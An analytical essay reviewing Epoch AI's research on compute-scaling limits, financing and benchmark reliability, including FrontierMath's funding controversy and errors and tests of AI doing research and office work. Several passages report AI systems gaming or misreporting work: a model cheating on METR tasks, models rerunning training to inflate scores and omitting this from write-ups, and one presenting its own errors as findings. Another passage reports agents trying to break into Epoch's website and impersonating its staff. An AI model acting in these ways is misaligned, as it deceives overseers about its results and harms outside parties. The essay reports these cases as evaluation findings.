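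Epoch counts chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million of them. Epoch's median projection was that a single run could use 100 million, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after allowing for chips held by rival companies or busy serving customers. The projections ranged from 20 million to 400 million.

This forecast has done well so far. Epoch also expected new chips to get 44% faster each year, so its range for the computing power sold worked out at 1.9 to 2.9 times more each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its research on the subject, the actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. TSMC has kept expanding too. In January 2026 it said it would spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's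 *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

### Data and the latency wall

Data is the only limit that would have blocked the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, and only if the model were trained on text alone. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for compute-optimal training of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the run would need about 800 trillion. Epoch filled the gap with images and video. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guessed that each image or second was worth 22 tokens of text. That would add 440 trillion tokens and raise the limit to about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But Epoch thought the true value could be anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and at 2 tokens, images and video would add only about 40 trillion.

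Epoch left synthetic data out of the estimate because the evidence was mixed. It speculated that generating such data would take about as much compute as training on it.

The latency wall limits how fast a model can be trained. A model's parameters are arranged in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before, so chips can share the work within a layer but cannot start the next one early. Epoch estimated that launching the calculation and passing results between chips takes at least about 14 microseconds per step. Each layer takes four steps on the way forward through the model and four on the way back, or about 110 microseconds in total. A model with 1,000 layers therefore needs at least 0.11 seconds per batch and can get through at most about 210 million batches in nine months.

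Developers can process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size this improves the model very little. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size people speculate OpenAI used for GPT-4, a run of 210 million batches would process about 13 quadrillion tokens. Delays grow when thousands of chips in different racks share a layer, which lowers the limit on training compute. Even so, Epoch's lowest estimate of that limit is 15 times the compute of the run it was testing.

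### Why a study of bottlenecks found room to grow

Combining the four limits, Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030. It expected power to limit growth first and chips second, but neither early enough to break the trend, mainly because suppliers were already expanding. Utilities, packaging plants and memory makers had announced growth that, added to better chips and longer runs, came close to the fourfold rate. Epoch only had to assume that they would carry out their plans and that one company could get a large share of the resulting supply.

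The report finds that the trend of the time can continue, which many people doubted in 2024, so it tempers expectations only for somebody who expects the same growth well into the 2030s. A training run of ten times 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is already at the very top of the range that power would allow, and at fourfold annual growth companies would want a run that size by late 2031 or 2032.

The cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch thought it plausible that a company would spend that much, but treated this as a separate question and did not forecast that any would.

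### Why training runs longer than nine months stop paying

Some of the growth in training compute has come from running the chips for longer. Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that longer runs had accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018.

A company that wants the best model it can have by a certain release date faces a trade-off. If it starts training earlier, the run gets more time, but the company is stuck with older chips and older methods. If it waits, it can use better ones for a shorter time. Let t be the length of the run in years, and let g be the rate at which chips and algorithms improve together. The useful work done by the release date is then proportional to:

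t × e⁻ᵍᵗ

This is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

On the existing trend, runs would reach this length in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time stopped growing and companies did nothing to compensate, fourfold growth in compute would fall to 2.9-fold. They could make up the difference with more chips, but that would put more pressure on the supply of chips and power.

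Limiting training runs to 8.6 months has little effect on Epoch's August 2024 conclusion. Epoch's estimate that a 5 GW campus could support 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP assumed a run of more than 300 days, and the shorter run would reduce that compute by about an eighth.

### Longer waits for larger projects

The strongest case that Epoch has published for a slowdown in compute concerns construction. A 2025 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, starts from the observation that investors will not put up a trillion dollars at once. They pay for one expansion, see whether the new models make money, and then decide on the next. Each cycle includes the time it takes to build:

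| What the company has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

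The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. Yafah Edelman, who works at Epoch, began the research with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. So money from the circle that critics accuse of paying for alarm about AI helped pay for an argument that AI progress will slow.

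Companies can beat these times. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two was normal. The paper says the effect might be half as large as estimated, but expresses confidence in its direction.

In an April 2025 paper on AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months and their hardware cost every 13 months. If those trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. This projection extrapolates from what companies had been building and, unlike the August 2024 report, doesn't test what they could obtain. The 9 GW is nearly twice the most that Epoch had thought likely at a single campus, so a machine of that size would probably have to be spread over several.

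### What Epoch's growth rates measure

Epoch has published several growth rates for computing power that look alike and describe different things.

| Series | What it counts | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× (doubles in 9 months) | Since 2024 |
| Single-site record | Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× (doubles in 7 months) | Since August 2024 |
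| Leading supercomputers | Performance of the top machines | 2.5× (doubles in 9 months) | 2019 to 2025 |
| Largest training runs | FLOP used to train one model | 5× | Since 2020 |

The figure for new capacity dates from October 2026 and replaced a faster one. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* had reported growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most of the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of starting date. Epoch AI now reports that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and 2.5-fold a year since then. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold average 3.3-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

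Sales also differ from the stock of chips in use, which includes chips sold earlier. In January 2026 Epoch put that stock at over 15 million H100 equivalents, drawing more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The record for a single site is a weaker guide to the total, because companies can break it by concentrating chips they would otherwise have spread out. Epoch AI lists Colossus as the record holder in February 2025, with 200,000 H100 equivalents. By 2026 the record had passed to a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents and a power capacity of 1.1 GW. That is already within the range Epoch had forecast for 2030.

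The table shows that training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Longer training runs account for part of the gap, but they may soon reach their limit. Much of the rest must come from companies putting a larger share of the world's chips into their biggest models, and that share cannot grow forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have room to grow for now. But if they started with a quarter of the total, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within three years. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that continued scaling would require the whole build-out to accelerate. Spending on it was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

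### A shortage of chips for running models

Companies also need chips for inference, which means running their models for customers. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how much text the world's chips could produce. They imagined all 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

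A model first processes the user's whole request at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored data about the conversation so far, so memory speed becomes the limit. Long conversations slow this down considerably because there is more to fetch. After adjusting their model to fit 111 real experiments, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million in response to very long ones, such as those from AI agents working through a large body of code.

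They estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers processed. If every programmer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, programmers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The top of that range is a fifth of what the chips could supply for short requests, but eight times what they could supply for the longest. At these growth rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

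The supply figures are much more certain than the demand figures. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a company can serve far more tokens with a smaller model. Supply for the requests most at risk has also grown faster than the pair expected. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. But some kind of shortage had begun by May, when Anthropic was already cutting customers' quotas at busy hours. Such a shortage could slow training indirectly, because chips that serve customers are unavailable for research.

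### Whether lenders will pay for it

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch could trace almost $50 billion of debt tied to the plan.

Anthropic borrowed little of this itself. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom did not back and which would be repaid last. A similar arrangement, with Google as guarantor,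 raised $15.2 billion for five data centres.

Epoch concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The case supports that conclusion for the near term, since lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. It is weaker evidence about a downturn, because the guarantors are suppliers that profit from the boom, and an event that stopped Anthropic paying would probably hurt them too. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such deals "shadow borrowing" because the companies owe something very like debt that mostly does not appear on their balance sheets.

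Epoch has also found signs of financial strain. Infrastructure spending by the five largest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing only about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow the difference, and several had started to, but they could not do so for many years if those growth rates continued.

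### Did the best models need so much compute?

This work would matter less if developers could build better models without larger training runs, and figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that they can. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

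Most of the Claude models are far below the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2024 and reach 3.6 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, at least 36 times what those Claude models used. Starting instead from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch's August 2024 report, it would reach 1.3 × 10²⁷, at least 13 times what they used.

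The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch's trend describes the largest runs and Kaplan's figure covers most of one company's models. Anthropic's biggest models may have used more compute. But the largest run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In July 2025 that was almost three times above the trend from the August 2024 report, but by December 2026 the trend had overtaken it. Unless some company has trained a larger model in secret, the largest runs are growing more slowly than fourfold a year, even though the chips for larger ones exist.

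Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. It is unclear whether these outsiders include Epoch, which does not appear to have published an estimate for any Claude model of 2026. They do include at least one independent forecaster, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He lowered his guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, but still thinks that the larger Fable and Mythos models took more than 10²⁶. If Epoch has made the same mistake with other closed models, its estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute is too high.

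Kaplan also gave examples of models that improved without better pretraining. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

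Fast algorithmic progress even gives companies a reason to keep their runs small. A higher g in the formula for the best run length means a shorter run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would drop from 8.6 months to 4.6, because a company would lose more by committing to today's methods.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending supports this view. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. But the final training run is now a small part of what the company does with its chips. The New Carlisle data centre could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days with its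 chips at 30% of their top speed.

A shortage of compute can therefore slow AI down, but mainly by limiting how many ideas researchers can test. The 2025 essay on lead times made this distinction. It applied its forecast to a company's total compute and predicted that training runs would keep growing for another year or two. Some algorithms also work better at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who sits on Epoch's board, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, a company that cannot increase its compute will also find fewer useful algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress.

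The ceilings from August 2024 are now a poor guide to how fast capabilities improve. The lowest, 10²⁸ FLOP, is a hundred times what Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. The growth of total computing power is a better guide, and so far it has held steady at about 2.5-fold a year.

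## What benchmark scores say about real work

The compute behind a model is now a poor guide to how good it is, so people have to judge models mainly by testing them. They usually take a high benchmark score to mean that a model can do the work the test represents.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, defends this reading for software. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the company's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public code. He calls the benchmark "a reliable proxy" for coding ability. His best evidence, which comes from outside the benchmark, is that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI.

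Epoch's own FrontierMath has run into most of the problems a benchmark can have.

### How a score can mislead

Some benchmark questions may be flawed. Clark points out that about 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, are wrong or ambiguous. Such errors mostly make a good model look worse than it is, because it loses marks for correct answers.

Prior access to a benchmark's questions can inflate a model's score. A model trained on the questions may recall the answers. A developer that has read them may also, even unintentionally, prepare its model for that style of problem.

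Testers also have to decide how long a model may think, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and what counts as success. These choices can change the result greatly, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated on some tasks, and according to R&D World, its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

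Finally, test writers favour tasks that a program can grade. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most benchmarks of AI research reward progress on narrow problems with a checkable result. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, contributors to Epoch's newsletter, similarly worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. In June 2026, Epoch AI published their alternative, a list of more than sixty tasks that make up research at an AI company, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can already do it.

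### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were doing too well on older mathematics tests. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right. This makes grading easy and objective, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, because a research result usually needs a proof and FrontierMath doesn't grade the model's reasoning.

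At first, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. The result made a strong impression because the benchmark was supposed to be secret and independent.

It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the company had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch was holding back those 50 to check OpenAI's results, but the set was still unfinished in January 2025. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most had believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

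Fortune (2025) reported that the story came out because an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He wrote that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors.

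There is no evidence that OpenAI used the problems to improve o3, and it had little time to do so. But Epoch let OpenAI, a client, own a test of OpenAI's product, and agreed by contract not to disclose this. This is a more serious lapse than anything known about Epoch's dealings with its philanthropic funder. OpenAI also had an interest in making its model look capable, which would exaggerate the pace of AI progress.

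### Why Epoch's score for o3 was lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. When Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, it scored about 10%, well under half the figure OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. It may have given the model more computing power for each question. It may also have used different problems, since an early version of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch tested o3 on 290.

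The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap must come from the settings or the model. ARC Prize, an organisation that had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model.

OpenAI's December results did include a lower bound that matched Epoch's 10%, according to BusinessGhana. But the higher number made the news, and customers could not get the system that had achieved it.

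Epoch therefore published a result that embarrassed a client. It did the same to xAI, which paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and got a score of 2% on the hardest problems. (That figure may be a little low, because 8 of the 48 attempts ran into network errors and Epoch marked most such attempts wrong.)

### Errors in 42% of the problems

By late 2025 FrontierMath had two parts. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. In November Epoch raised the token limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because models were increasingly running out. Scores from before and after the change are therefore hard to compare.

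In January 2026, errors came to light in two Tier 4 problems. Epoch's grader had been rejecting the correct answer to one, which GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved, and the other had a mistake in its wording. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems.

Epoch finished checking these by hand in June. It found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

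The errors lowered the absolute scores. If a third of the problems had fatal errors in the question or answer, a flawless mathematician might have scored only about two-thirds, and a model at 40% was closer to the maximum achievable score than it appeared. Epoch's best-known benchmark therefore made AI look weaker than it was for a year and a half. Nobody has suggested that Epoch did this deliberately, and the correction made progress look faster.

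| Date | Model | Problems | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best available | Original set | Under 2% | Epoch |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | Original set | 25.2% | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, public version | 290 problems | About 10% | Epoch |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 10% | Epoch |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Tier 4 | 2% | Epoch |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 38% | Epoch |
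| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4 | 19% | Epoch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 98% | OpenAI |

Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, as the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, gives as 97.6%. Epoch has published two of the 43 Tier 4 problems, and 40 correct answers on the other 41 would give 97.6%.

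OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so a sceptic could discount OpenAI's results, but that access can't explain the general rise in scores. Google has never had it, yet its models went from 10% to 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 within half a year, perhaps partly because of the larger token limit.

Mathematicians' use of AI also suggests that the scores reflected real progress. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose that they use AI. Still, although FrontierMath was flawed in nearly every way a benchmark can be, its scores correctly indicated that AI was rapidly getting better at mathematics.

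### Can a model make its own research discovery?

Success in one field may be a poor predictor of success in another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks at launch but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. AI research is an especially important case, because some people expect AI that can do it to speed up its own development.

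*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that covers a whole research project, from first idea to final analysis. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours on an AI chip, equivalent to running one chip for four months, and had no internet access.

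Owen and Bye measured success as a share of the improvement SDPO had achieved. On a generous reading, Sol managed 35%. But its method made training much slower, and some of the apparent gain came from repeating near-identical runs. At equal training times and without those repeats, its share fell to 15%, and even this seemed to come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

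Training involves some luck, so anyone who repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good result. Both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores but did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check everything such a model reported, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

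One result on one problem is weak evidence. The comparison is also harsh, because SDPO is a published success. Most research ideas fail, and a good scientist with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might also have scored 15%. Owen and Bye do not report how human researchers would have done under those conditions.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released before the report came out. The SDPO paper was probably in these models' training data, so the researchers could test only whether they could implement the method, not whether they would have invented it. The models still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of SDPO that it presented without mentioning the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several poor results. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper. These failures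 partly answer the objection about luck and harsh comparisons, because reproducing a known method is much easier than inventing one.

Other researchers reached a similar result using a different method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that scientists had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results. The two studies cover only three research problems between them, but in both, models were better at carrying out experiments than at judging what the experiments showed.

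### Can a model do Epoch's own work?

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe giving six models 11 tasks across five kinds of work, including graphic design, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

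*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff graded the models' output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission, because even with two-thirds of the requirements met, someone would still have to find and fix the rest.

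The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, and worst at work that needed judgement. Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

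In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors to both leading models and on four other models. Again, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, even though the two successors had the highest ECI scores.

Epoch wrote the tasks, set the standard and did the grading, and its work may not resemble anyone else's. It also dropped an easier task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for a test meant to stay difficult, but models will always fail a test that keeps only the tasks they fail. If Epoch had included the chart at full marks, the average would have been about 68%, and Epoch would have concluded that AI could do one task in twelve.

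A larger test outside Epoch also found a low success rate, though it has risen about sixfold. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later passed 15.8%.

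People who use the newest models for their own work can get a more favourable impression. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argues that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its gaps are now hard to describe. He asked the model to make something impressive and let it choose what to make. Epoch asked for specific pieces of work to a fixed standard, so a model could easily impress Mollick and still fail Epoch's tasks.

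### Was the alarm about Mythos hype?

The third study deals with danger more directly than most of Epoch's work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could secure their software first.

Sceptics thought the danger was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice. An article from the think tank CEPA attributed part of the concern to a deliberate publicity campaign in support of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they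 are meant to restrain. This accusation resembles the one against Epoch's funder, but is aimed at a company.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a signed essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Timothée Chauvin, Alexander Barry, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho examined the public evidence. They distinguished between finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) and turning a known weakness into a working attack (exploit development).

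An analysis of exploit development combined results from about fifteen benchmarks into one score per model and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The sceptics had relied partly on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and on benchmarks that were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

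The essay allows for flawed tests. In ExploitGym, one of its benchmarks, a model must use each of 898 real weaknesses to run code of its choice. The benchmark's creators estimated that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses, so the essay treats 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or higher leads to the same conclusion. The test settings were harder to control. Many of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and the rules varied. Some benchmarks allowed one attempt, while another counted a success in any of sixteen attempts.

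The evidence on vulnerability discovery was weaker. Serious weaknesses in records from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been far better at finding them, or companies may have suddenly spent far more money looking. One check came from curl, a widely used project whose code many experts and AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. The researchers concluded that older models were already good at discovery and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered.

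Overall, they concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". If everybody had access to them, companies would have to fix weaknesses much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

The main objection is that benchmarks leave out defenders. Real companies monitor their networks and respond when something looks wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, but left tests against active defences for later. Even some people who had raised the alarm were unsure. Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

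Later incidents showed that AI agents do attack real systems. In July 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in another organisation's safety test tried to break into Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but the agents reached no private data. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the benchmark results as an artefact of the laboratory, though neither shows how well such models would do against a determined defence.

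Other models also caught up quickly. The trend in the June essay implied that models would reach Mythos Preview's level in about November. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171 on a later version of the security index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, had reached 160. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, but if they are roughly right, the jump that looked exceptional in April was part of a faster trend.

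### Slower progress, or a stricter reading of scores?

The studies of research and office work suggest that some claims about what AI can already do are too strong. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. A few weeks later, the same model could not do 11 ordinary tasks at a small research organisation to the standard of its staff. Anyone who took Brockman's statement to mean that companies could now replace most office workers should expect that to take longer.

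It is much harder to infer slower progress from these results, because a test on one date measures a level, and the pace depends on how that level changes. Epoch measured o3 at 10% instead of the reported 25%, but this 15-point gap was not a sign that AI was stalling. In the next 17 months the best score rose by 84 points, helped somewhat by longer token limits and corrected questions. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

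If the gap between scores and work persisted, it would imply slower progress. In mathematics the gap seems to have been brief, since researchers were already using AI widely by the time models had nearly mastered FrontierMath. It may last longer in jobs where no program can check the work. Epoch has not yet repeated these tests for long enough to measure how long the gap lasts, and changes to the tasks will make any trend harder to see.

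Hong, Burnham and Bye also argue that slow economic effects so far may be a poor guide to the future. If an employer can hand over a task only once a model meets every requirement, an improvement from 40% to 65% has little effect compared with a smaller one from 95% to 100%. Many tasks could reach 100% at around the same time. In an earlier version of the experiment, Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch, and the AI failed every task. He still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

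## The argument that full automation is decades away

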